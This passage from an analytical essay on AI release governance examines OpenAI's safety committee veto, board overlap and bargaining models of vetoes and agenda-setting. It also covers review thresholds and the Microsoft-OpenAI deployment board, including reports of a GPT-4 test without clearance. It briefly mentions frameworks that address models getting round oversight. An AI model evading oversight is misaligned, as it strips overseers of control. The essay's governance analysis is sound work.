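Christiano's arrival may also have made it harder to block a release. Suppose that the committee must approve a launch by a majority of its members. With four members it needed three yes votes, so two members could block the launch. With five members it still needs three, so blocking now takes three refusals. If Christiano is more cautious than his colleagues, his vote may more than make up for this. But two members who could once have stopped a launch together now need a third. (If the committee instead has to vote for a halt, three votes were necessary before and are necessary now.)

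### The same people on both sides of the contract

The committee's veto rests on a resolution of the Foundation's board and a contract between the Foundation and the Group. Both can change, though the count treats the veto as fixed. The same nine people make up all of one organization's board and most of the other's.

If the committee refused a launch and the Group went ahead anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the Group's directors. Nine of the eleven people making that decision would also be Group directors. Three of those nine would be reviewers whose refusal the Group had just ignored. Together with Kolter and Christiano, they would have five votes, one short of a majority.

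The directors outside the committee could also avoid a confrontation by changing its powers beforehand. OpenAI's board set those powers in 2024 by unanimous written consent, but it would need unanimity again only if it acted without a meeting. Since July 2026, the directors outside the committee have had six votes, just enough to narrow its authority or replace its members at a meeting, unless the Foundation's bylaws require more.

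It would be difficult for OpenAI to abolish the committee's power to halt releases. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this power, so removing it would break the agreement, even with notice. Smaller changes look more feasible. The boards could read "safety and security" more narrowly, or give the committee less time to review a model. OpenAI might argue that such a change was not material and that it owed no notice.

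California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the Group on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The threat of such a suit could discourage OpenAI from overriding the committee. But this one came four months after the break-in, and legal action that slow would probably come too late to stop a disputed launch.

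### Two formal delays

The best evidence of how the committee works comes from testimony in a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, one of its founders. In May 2026, Kolter testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance and reports that Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

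Delays of this kind suggest that launches wait for the committee's review, since otherwise a request for data would not hold anything up. That fits an approval right, under which a model stays unreleased unless the committee approves it. Sizov (2026) likewise reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, its flagship of September 2026. The testimony also means that the committee can at least delay launches in practice.

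The published excerpts are weak evidence that the committee changed what OpenAI would have done. They do not identify the models, the length of the delays or what engineers fixed in the meantime. Managers might have postponed the same launches once they saw the same test results. If so, the committee got the outcome it wanted without causing it, as Luxembourg did in the early European Community.

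Managers may not have pushed back because they accepted that the committee's word was final, or because the requests disrupted their plans too little to be worth contesting. Accepting a two-week delay to a minor model, for example, would not show that they would also accept a refusal to release a flagship model just as a competitor was about to launch. Kolter also spoke of requesting delays rather than ordering them, though a formal request from a body that can halt a release may have the same effect as an order.

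His account does not show that the committee has ever overruled a board majority. Showing that would require evidence that the other directors wanted to launch and that the committee's refusal stopped them. Since the two boards and the committee share so many members, they may settle disagreements in conversation before anyone votes, in which case the veto could have great influence but leave little trace.

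### Staff, overlap and the missing report

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Group "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

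Under the memorandum, the Group must supply, free of charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Managers therefore cannot lawfully deny the committee resources if the Foundation's board insists on them. But nine of the board's eleven members are also directors of the Group, which would bear the cost. The agreement on services is not public, so the committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. If that help comes from the Group's employees, they presumably report to the managers whose work the committee reviews.

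The coalition criticizes the overlap because it thinks even the most conscientious director of both bodies would struggle to keep track of which one she is acting for and what she owes it. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training for these directors by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The coalition argued in 2025 that if these directors are loyal mainly to the Group, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss the Group's directors would be "effectively meaningless".

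Before Christiano joined, the coalition counted six of the ten Foundation directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince, for instance, run companies that buy OpenAI's products. Of the six, only D'Angelo sits on the SSC. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform Poe. A business tie does not determine how a director votes, but such ties are less common on the committee than among the other directors. That gives some reason to expect its members to refuse launches that the others would accept.

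The Foundation also has a financial interest in the Group. At the restructuring it held a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only duty forbids members to weigh such gains in a safety decision, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a director has done so.

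OpenAI says the overlap is deliberate and is meant to let the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". In October 2025 it called the resulting structure the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry. Having reviewers who are also directors of the Group does have some advantages. They hear about a model before it is ready to launch, and a manager who ignores them has to face them at the next board meeting. A committee of outsiders would be more independent but might learn of problems later.

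The overlap was supposed to shrink by 28 October 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was appointed shortly afterward, about seven weeks before the deadline. His appointment clearly meets the Delaware Department of Justice's condition that at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, stay off the Group's board.

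California's version is less clear. It requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the existing directors had to leave the Group's board. OpenAI's statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board supports this reading. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum.

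Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap from nine people to eight, while adding a new one left it at nine. But the appointment brought in someone with the relevant expertise, which Not For Private Gain had asked for in 2025. According to Sizov, Christiano believes that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. His views probably differ from management's at least as much as those of any existing director.

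The Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain expected the first one around the anniversary of the restructuring and called for it to explain when the committee had delayed releases and who had told it about safety incidents. News coverage up to mid-November 2026 shows no sign of the report, although the memorandum sets no exact date for it. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has published its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and plans to publish one every year.

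### The case for an overlapping veto

Even if OpenAI raised its quotas until the veto was redundant, a separate committee might still affect releases by changing the question its members have to answer or by leaving a record of their answer.

The Group's directors have a duty to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but they may treat a launch date as a commercial matter, which the duty does not cover. Committee members cannot do this, because the duty covers all their decisions. This argument would be stronger if the duty applied only to the committee. It also depends on what OpenAI counts as "safety and security", which the company has not explained.

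A written record would make the duty easier to enforce. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require documents, written at the time of each important decision, showing that the committee had considered only the mission. A director who knows that Bonta's lawyers may read her reasons has grounds to ask for another test. This could change her vote on both the committee and the board, an effect that a count of coalitions would miss. But so far the public knows of the two formal delays only because Musk went to court.

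The strongest argument is that the SSC's approval power would survive a change in the Group's board. OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, and new investors may want different directors. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders can already remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On a board of nine, that is three people, enough to remove D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. They would stay on the SSC because it belongs to the Foundation, and the contract would still require the Group to get the committee's approval.

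A majority of the Foundation's directors chooses the Group's directors and can probably rewrite the committee's powers. OpenAI could guard against this by requiring the committee's consent to any reduction in its powers. The six other directors could then no longer weaken the veto on their own, but they would also find it harder to reform a committee that misused it.

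## Refusing, amending and proposing compared

OpenAI's safety committee can refuse a launch, but managers choose which launch to propose. A reviewer in that position may have to choose between wider access than she wants and no release. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the standard account of such choices, now known as the setter model.

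In the agenda-setter model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest budget that voters will approve. He puts a single figure to a referendum. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback budget that the law sets and he cannot change. They can't hold out for a figure they like better, because nobody else may propose one. In most release decisions, the developer's managers are in the superintendent's position, and the default outcome replaces the fallback budget.

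### A launch under different rules

The scale of access is the same as before, from 0 (no release, the default for a new model) to 10 (unrestricted). The developer wants 10, the reviewer wants 3, and the median member of the board wants 7. Everyone knows what the others want.

The median member is the fourth of the seven directors, ranked by how much access they want. With a quota of four, he decides any vote between two options because at least three other directors share his preference. The three who want less access than he does agree with him if he prefers the more restrictive option, and the three who want more agree with him if he prefers the less restrictive one.

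Suppose first that the reviewer has no rights. The developer proposes 10, and the board compares that with no release, which is 0. The median member prefers 7, which is closer to 10 than to 0, so the board approves 10. The board doesn't vote on 7 because nobody proposes it.

Now suppose the reviewer can amend the proposal but not block it. The board chooses between the two versions and then decides whether to release the model on the chosen terms. If the developer proposes 10 without anticipating an amendment, the reviewer offers slightly more than 4. The median member is three points from both 4 and 10, so he narrowly prefers the reviewer's version, and access ends up at about 4. A developer that anticipates this proposes 7 instead, which no amendment can beat. The right to amend therefore lowers access from 10 to 7, even though the reviewer never uses it.

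A reviewer with only a veto can limit access to 6. Her favourite point is 3 and no release is 0, so she will accept anything up to three points above her favourite. Cameron and McCarty explain in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (2004) that, in general, someone with a veto and a favourite point p will accept anything between the default q and 2p − q. Here 2p − q is 6, so the developer proposes 6 and the board approves it.

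The veto has cut access by four points, but the reviewer likes 6 no better than no release. This assumes that she accepts when she is indifferent, though she would strictly prefer a proposal of 5.9 to no release. All the benefit of agreement goes to the developer and the board. The veto protects her from anything worse than the default, but it gets her nothing more when the developer is well informed.

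Finally, suppose the reviewer makes the proposal and the board can only accept or reject it. She proposes 3. The median member is four points from 3 and seven from 0, so the board approves it and she gets exactly what she wants.

Adding an amendment right to her veto would not help her here. The developer would still propose 6, and if she offered 3 instead, the board would choose 6. A developer that forgot about her veto and proposed 10 would do worse, because she could offer 3, and directors who expected her to refuse 10 would vote for 3 as the only way to get a release.

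### After the launch

Now suppose the model is already available at level 8, and stays there unless the board approves a change. The median member prefers level 7, so he will accept only changes that leave access between 6 and 8. The developer would like more than 8 but can't get it. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when the default is at or above the median's favourite, a setter who wants more can do no better than keep the default.

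The reviewer's veto changes nothing, because there is no proposal for her to stop. A right to amend doesn't help her either, since the developer can avoid an amendment by submitting nothing. But if she has the right to propose, she can lower access to 6, which satisfies the median member as much as 8 did.

The table repeats the calculation for other defaults, assuming the developer foresees any amendment. The developer makes the proposal in every column except the last.

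| Default | Reviewer has no rights | Amendment right | Veto | Right to propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no release) | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

A proposer can get more from the people who must consent when the default is worse for them. A reviewer with a veto does better if the default is limited access at level 2 than if it is no release. At level 2 she is nearly satisfied, so she will accept nothing above 4. Romer and Rosenthal found the same pattern in school budgets. Most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them, because they can more easily refuse a request for more when the school already has some money. A company could strengthen its reviewer's position by letting a few vetted customers use every new model automatically. But the reviewer could then no longer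 withhold a model from those customers, even if she thought it too dangerous for anyone.

The pattern also applies if approvals expire after a year unless the board renews them. For a model at level 8, this would change the default from 8 to 0. Access would then fall to 6 at renewal if the reviewer has a veto, but rise to 10 if she has no rights, because the median member prefers unrestricted access to withdrawing the product. In the 1970s, when Congress was considering bills that would have required a review of every federal programme from a base of zero every five years, Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could give more power to agencies whose programmes nobody wanted to lose. An expiry date could likewise backfire at an AI company unless the reviewer can refuse the renewal or propose her own terms.

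Evidence from American budgets supports the idea that a veto is more useful to people who want less of something than to people who want more. Cameron and McCarty cite Kiewiet and McCubbins's (1988) study of spending bills, which found that the veto gave presidents strong power to cut budgets but much less power to raise them. Before launch, a safety reviewer resembles a president who wants cuts, but if she wants to add safeguards or withdraw a model after launch, she is closer to a president who wants Congress to spend more.

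### What the ranking depends on

In the example, the right to propose ranks above the veto before launch, and the veto ranks above an amendment right that the developer foresees. That order can change with any of the conditions that Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, says must be specified before anyone can predict a result: what the setters and the voters want, the rules, how far ahead the voters look, and who knows what. He concedes that the setter model imposes a highly restrictive structure on politics.

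A more permissive reviewer would prefer the right to amend. If her favourite were 4 instead of 3, she would accept anything up to 8, so a veto would limit access only to 8, while the right to amend would still bring it to 7. When the default is no release, amending serves the reviewer better than vetoing whenever the median member's favourite is less than twice hers. A reviewer should therefore ask for the right to amend if her board is sympathetic, and for a veto if her colleagues want far wider access than she does.

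The right to propose is so powerful only because nobody can change the proposal. If the developer can amend the reviewer's proposal of 3, it counters with 10, and the median member, who favors 7, chooses 10 as the closer of the two. To avoid this, the reviewer has to propose 7. She would now do better with her veto, which would have held access to 6.

Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) is the classic analysis of the difference between closed rules, which forbid amendments, and open rules, which allow them. In their model, members divide a sum of money by majority vote, and a randomly chosen member proposes first. Suppose there are three members and the sum halves with every round of delay. If a proposal fails under a closed rule, each member can expect a third of the remaining half, which is a sixth of the original sum. The proposer needs only one other vote, so they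 offer one member a sixth and keep five sixths.

Under an open rule, a randomly chosen member other than the proposer may either call a vote or offer an amendment, which starts a new round. She will call the vote only if her share is at least half of what the proposer keeps, because she could take the proposer's place a round later, when the sum has halved. Since either of the other members might be chosen, the proposer offers each of them a quarter and keeps half. The threat of amendment cuts the proposer's share from 83 per cent to 50 per cent, even though no one offers an amendment. The direction of this effect carries over to a launch and matches the fall from 10 to 7 in the example, but the percentages don't carry over, because access to a model is not a sum that directors split among themselves.

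A reviewer with only a veto could do as well as a proposer if she could bind herself in advance. If the developer knew that she would refuse anything above 3, it would propose 3, which it prefers to no release. An ordinary threat isn't enough, because the developer knows she has reason to accept a proposal of 5, which is two points from what she wants, when no release is three points away. A company could make the threat believable with a written standard that forbids her to approve anything above 3. Such a standard would conflict with the kind of discretion that OpenAI's committee has, but a committee with that discretion will find it harder to convince managers that it will refuse.

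The median member's importance also depends on how much directors mind outcomes that differ from the ones they prefer. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of three voters deciding how much to spend on a new bridge, where some mind overspending more than others. The voter whose consent limits the budget changes several times as the old bridge gets better. A developer in that situation needs to know how strongly each director feels, as well as the order of their preferred outcomes.

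Most launch decisions involve more than one dimension and more than one vote, and managers whose first plan fails can propose another. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who proposes a series of policies, each put to a vote against the policy left in place by earlier votes. The setter obtains her favourite outcome regardless of the initial default, even though voters look ahead and she cannot make binding promises. The result requires a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds when policies can vary in many ways.

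On a single scale, a board that has reached 7 will refuse every further change, so a setter who wants 10 gets stuck. But a real launch combines decisions about customers, features, safeguards and timing, so managers can put together a different majority for each step. A veto protects its holder from this because she can refuse every proposal, but refusing preserves only the default in force when she starts.

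A proposer who controls the tests gains a further advantage. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who can design an experiment to persuade the person with the veto. When the two sides are likely to disagree enough, the proposer does best by revealing only part of the truth, and an experiment with two possible results can do this. A pass/fail safety test designed by the developer is worryingly close to such an experiment.

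McCarty (2000), in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, examined proposal and veto rights together and concluded that studying either alone can lead to misjudging both. In his model, each member has some chance of proposing how to divide a dollar, and a veto that a certain number of other members can override. According to Wikisum's *McCarty*, graduate students' notes that carry a warning not to rely on them, a veto is useful only to someone patient enough to use it, and vetoes stop mattering when one side holds nearly all the proposal rights.

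The default explains why that last claim is consistent with the example, in which the veto lowers access from 10 to 6 even though only the developer can propose. In both cases, the veto guarantees its holder only what she would get from the default. When members divide a dollar, someone who vetoes every offer ends up with nothing, so a lone proposer can buy her consent for almost nothing. But the safety reviewer much prefers no release to unrestricted access, so the guarantee is valuable to her.

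### Why a strong veto may never be used

The reviewer in the example never uses her veto because the developer knows that she would refuse anything above 6 and asks for 6. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the power a veto gives someone cannot be inferred from how often they use it. A safety committee that has approved every launch for five years may have been lucky, like Luxembourg, or managers may have trimmed each plan to what it would accept.

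Presidents do veto bills, though, and Cameron and McCarty's main explanation is that Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will accept. The same uncertainty can lead a reviewer to refuse a launch. Suppose the developer can't tell whether the reviewer is strict, with a favourite of 3, or mild, with a favourite of 6. A strict reviewer accepts anything up to 6. A mild one accepts even 10, because it is four points from her favourite and no release is six points away.

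The developer can propose 6, which either type of reviewer will accept, or risk proposing 10, which a strict reviewer will refuse. Proposing 10 brings an average of 10 × (1 − π) points of access, where π is the chance that the reviewer is strict. This is more than 6 if π is less than 40 per cent. A developer that puts π at 30 per cent therefore has good reason to propose 10, even though a strict reviewer would veto the proposal and the model would stay unreleased.

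Vetoes become more likely as the developer's and reviewer's preferences diverge. A developer that wants only 8 will propose it and risk a veto if the chance of a strict reviewer is below 25 per cent, while one that wants 6 has no reason to take a risk. A company can therefore have fewer refusals because its managers have become more cautious, even though its reviewers are just as strict.

A developer can usually revise a refused launch and try again, which changes both sides' calculations. Suppose the developer plans to propose 10 first and 6 if the reviewer refuses, but there is some chance that a refusal will end the project. A mild reviewer would accept 10 if it were the only offer, but by refusing it she may get 6, her favourite. On average, she gains from refusing whenever the chance that the project ends is below two thirds. Cameron calls this a strategic veto, in which the president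 refuses a bill he prefers to the status quo in order to get a better one.

The prospect of a second attempt makes the gamble more attractive to the developer. If the project has a 70 per cent chance of being abandoned after a refusal, a mild reviewer accepts the first offer, and the developer will propose 10 as long as the chance that she is strict is below 49 per cent. With no second attempt, the limit was 40 per cent. In practice, a major AI company would rarely abandon a flagship model after one refusal, so mild reviewers would have a strong reason to refuse at first. Managers then couldn't easily tell whether a refusal came from real alarm or was a bargaining tactic.

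Cameron's theory makes a similar prediction about important bills, which usually return after a veto. Under the theory, when the president and Congress disagree, the president is more likely to veto important bills than minor ones, but gets smaller concessions and may have to veto the bill again. Near the end of a legislative session, the president is less likely to veto important bills because there is no later offer to wait for. A safety committee that meets the night before an announced launch date may be in the same position, unless it is willing to move the date.

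All of this depends on real uncertainty. With full information, repeated proposals lead to the same result as a single one (Primo 2002, as described by Cameron and McCarty). Theorists also disagree about how much a reviewer gains by keeping her views private. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, found that when both sides are patient, a veto player's private information can destroy most of the proposer's bargaining power. Under some conditions, however, the same game has other solutions, in which the proposer does as well as if he could commit to his future offers.

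A reviewer may also speak before the developer makes its proposal. In a model by Matthews (1989), a president's statement carries no penalty and binds nobody, but it can still convey information. A president who would happily sign the bill Congress most wants has reason to say so, while all the others threaten a veto, including a few who are bluffing. Congress can't tell the threats apart, but it learns that the president is probably harder to satisfy, so it offers larger concessions. A safety committee's early warning about a launch could work the same way, leaving no formal refusal for outsiders to count.

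The evidence from American politics is fairly strong. Cameron's book used data on all 434 presidential vetoes over several decades from the start of the Truman administration, according to Wikisum's *Cameron*, another set of student notes. Cameron and McCarty report that his data strongly supported the predictions about threats and substantially supported those about concessions and deadlines. They also cite Gilmour's finding that newspapers had predicted most vetoes in advance. Congress presumably could have predicted them too, so uncertainty can't explain every veto.

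The rival explanation is that Congress sometimes wants a veto. In Groseclose and McCarty's model (2000), Congress sends the president a bill it knows he will reject, to show voters that his views are more extreme than they thought. They also found that presidents' approval ratings fell after vetoes. Managers at an AI company could similarly submit a launch they expect the safety committee to refuse, to persuade the other directors that the committee is unreasonable. If those directors can narrow the committee's powers, as they probably can at OpenAI, the committee may have to consider whether a justified refusal will lead them to do so.

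OpenAI's two formal delays fit the theory of uncertainty, since managers who always knew the committee's limits would have had no reason to exceed them. The delays also fit other explanations. Drafts of release plans would be better evidence than votes, because they could show that the committee changed a plan without refusing anything. For example, managers might plan to give a model to every customer, then settle for a smaller group because they expect the committee to object.

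These models assume that both sides know what a given level of access would do and disagree only about whether they want it. But safety reviews take place partly because nobody knows what that access would do. After a refusal, the developer may return with a better filter or a new test result. This can change what the reviewer wants as well as what she is offered, so a later approval may not be a concession by either side.

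### Agendas and vetoes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament offers the closest thing to a natural experiment, because treaty reforms changed its rights while most other institutions stayed the same. Rasmussen (2000) dates the changes to 1987, when the cooperation procedure began; 1994, when codecision followed; and 1999, when a reform of codecision took effect. Scholars disagreed about whether each step increased Parliament's power.

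Under the cooperation procedure, Parliament could amend a proposal that was before the Council of Ministers, where the national governments vote. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, endorsed the amendment, the Council could adopt it by a qualified majority of weighted votes but could change it only unanimously. Parliament could therefore make proposals that were, in Tsebelis's words, "easier to accept than to modify" (quoted in König and Poeter 2001). He called this conditional agenda-setting because it depended on the Commission's support.

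The hypothetical board shows why this might be worth more than a veto. Suppose the chief executive plays the Commission's part. If he endorses the reviewer's amendment, five of the seven directors can adopt it, but changing it takes all seven. Say the most cautious director wants 5. If the reviewer proposes 5, every director prefers that to no release, and any attempt to widen access fails because the cautious director won't agree. If the reviewer proposed 4, all seven would agree to raise it. Access ends up at 5, which is better for the reviewer than the 6 she would get with a veto. But if the chief executive withholds his endorsement, she has no more influence than she would with no rights at all.

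The first version of codecision gave Parliament a veto. If its talks with the Council failed, the Council could return to its own text, which became law unless Parliament rejected it. Parliament then had much the same choice as a reviewer who is offered 6. According to Tsebelis and colleagues (2001), the conventional view was that codecision had increased Parliament's powers, while revisionists argued that Parliament's conditional agenda-setting power under the older procedure had mattered more than the new veto.

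One difficulty for the revisionists is that the Commission also wrote the original proposals. If it agreed with an amendment, it could have included the idea in its first draft, so Parliament's amendment would matter mainly when the Commission had changed its mind or misjudged the Council. The answer also depends on what each institution wants. König and Poeter note that some scholars placed all three on a single scale from less to more European integration, while others thought the line-up varied from issue to issue.

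Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues tested the claims in *Legislative Procedures in the European Union* (2001) by tracing the legislative history of some 5,000 parliamentary amendments under the two procedures. But even a perfect count of successful amendments would measure power incompletely, because Parliament could have asked for less when it expected resistance, and the Commission could have given way before Parliament had to ask. In the release example, the right to amend lowers access from 10 to 7 without a single amendment, so a count would show no influence.

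*Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation* argues that the European Parliament interpreted gaps in the treaty in its own favour. Parliament then threatened not to cooperate unless the governments accepted its interpretations, and they wrote them into the Treaty of Amsterdam. Under the reformed procedure, the Council could no longer fall back on its own text when talks failed. Tsebelis and Garrett (2000), in *Legislative Politics in the European Union*, judged that Parliament had become the Council's equal as a legislator. Parliament's weak veto under the old procedure may thus have helped it obtain a better one.

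Later work questioned even that equality. According to *Bicameral politics in the European Union*, the Council gains a conditional agenda-setting power of its own because Parliament needs a larger majority at its second reading than at its first.

How much conditional agenda-setting would help a safety committee depends on who takes the Commission's role. A chief executive who wants 10 has no reason to endorse an amendment at 5, so a right that depends on his support will rarely help. It might work if an independent chair decided which amendments reach the board. A committee would also find it hard to change the rules as Parliament did. Parliament had its own voters, and governments needed its cooperation on many laws at once, whereas a committee of a company's board may owe its seats and powers to the directors it would be threatening.

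### Committees in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments remove some of these complications by giving people known rights and real money to divide. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, compared two kinds of committee in which one member had a veto. Each time a proposal failed, the sum shrank by 50 per cent in urgent committees and by 5 per cent in the others.

The advantage of holding a veto should depend heavily on the cost of delay. Suppose a committee of three is dividing a sum of money, each member is equally likely to propose, and one has a veto. Baron and Ferejohn's method predicts that she will average 43 per cent of the money in the urgent case and 84 per cent when waiting costs only 5 per cent. Without any veto, each member would average a third. No proposal can pass without her consent, so the others must offer her as much as she could expect by waiting, which is about 80 per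 cent of the sum when waiting costs 5 per cent.

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) reported in *Veto power in committees* that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without. Members without a veto were substantially more willing to compromise than those with one. The veto also substantially increased the proposer's power, which supports McCarty's view that veto and proposal rights interact. This suggests that a reviewer who can both refuse a launch and write the terms of the next proposal would have much more influence than a veto alone would give her.

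The predicted effect of patience probably understates a safety reviewer's bargaining position before launch. In the laboratory, every member loses money from each delay, including a member with a veto. A reviewer whose salary doesn't depend on the launch may lose nothing by waiting, while the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. If the reviewer owns shares in the company, or her colleagues blame her for the delay, she is more like a member of a committee that needs to decide quickly.

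People also care about fairness, which the setter model leaves out. Cameron and McCarty point to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers usually offer more than the theory predicts, and receivers sometimes reject small offers even though it costs them money. If a developer proposed exactly 6, leaving the reviewer no better off than with no release, the reviewer might well refuse. Proposing 5 would be safer. The game is only a rough guide, however, because it has no equivalent of a product already on the market, and professional duty may influence a director more than a sense of fairness influences a student.

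Most of the experiments end with a single agreement, whereas AI companies return to the same questions whenever they have a new model or extend access to one. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (Nunnari, 2011) analyses a committee in which each division of a dollar remains in force until members agree on another. Under these rules, the member with the veto gains over time because she can refuse any cut to her own share and can join a majority to cut someone else's.

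A reviewer of model releases would not benefit in the same way if each approval became the next default. In the release example, she wants 3 and has accepted 6. She can now block every attempt to widen access, but she needs someone else to propose a reduction, and neither the developer nor the board's median member wants one.

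## What reaches the reviewer, when, and with what evidence

A reviewer can block only the models submitted to her, and other people usually choose the evidence she sees. Before any vote, someone has to decide that a model needs review, run the tests and pass on the results. Managers who control these steps can launch a model without overruling a reviewer who holds a veto.

### What triggers a review

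Most rules call for a review when a model reaches a certain point, such as a public launch or a set level of dangerous capability, and someone has to judge whether it has reached that point. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its leadership would brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". Unless the committee has its own definition of "major", the managers who want a launch also decide whether the committee is briefed on it.

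Experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, even though such thresholds look more objective. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, assessed that part of the report with access to confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whoever judges whether a model has crossed the threshold decides whether the stricter rules apply. METR's review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

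Internal use is even harder to bring under review. As Not For Private Gain points out, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models deployed internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. This second document applies to models deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside testers, whereas under the newer document it "may solicit and obtain input". Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one, but it is the one that OpenAI can be penalised under SB 53 for not following.

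A reviewer whose job began at public launch would not yet have seen some of the Anthropic models that were already helping to build their successors. METR spent eleven weeks studying the company's research and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because staff used AI in their work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models responsible for this speedup were unreleased and finished training between July and October 2026.

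An approval can also go out of date. A developer may add web browsing to an approved model, or let customers retrain it on their own data, and treat the result as the same model. If the rules set a threshold for the model's capability, a new feature may not trigger a second review even when it changes what users can do.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body for reviewing models before release, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) gave the best public description of it in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them. They jointly defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which presumably includes use in a product such as Microsoft's search engine,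 Bing.

The companies' own teams prepared the evidence. They recorded how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and included adversarial tests and outside evaluations "as appropriate". Microsoft reported that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process. It later ran its own review of the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards. In its account of the joint board, Microsoft does not say who sat on it, how it voted or whether it could block a release.

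Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

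Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed it. The confirmation Madhyamam reports covers only the use of GPT-4, so the claim that clearance was missing rests on the magazine's interviews and documents. The summary also leaves unclear what Altman knew. It reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against the test, so someone at the company must have known of the plan.

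Based on Microsoft's 2023 description, a test on real Bing users seems to be a downstream deployment that should have gone to the board. The rules may have been different in 2022, or Microsoft may not have counted a trial as a release. Either way, Microsoft already had the model and could run it regardless of OpenAI's advice. A joint board with a formal veto would have had the same problem, because Microsoft, the partner it needed to restrain, also controlled the product.

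The joint safety board's verdicts may also have been misreported to OpenAI's directors. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that he told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. The account is a journalist's reconstruction and does not establish whether Altman knew his statement was wrong. If the account is accurate, two of the enhancements could have gone ahead while the directors believed that safety reviewers had cleared them.

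Toner could discover this without a veto because she had the right to see the paperwork and a reason to ask for it. A company can make such errors less likely by having reviewers send their decisions directly to the board, with a list of the versions and features each decision covers.

### What reviewers knew before the Hugging Face break-in

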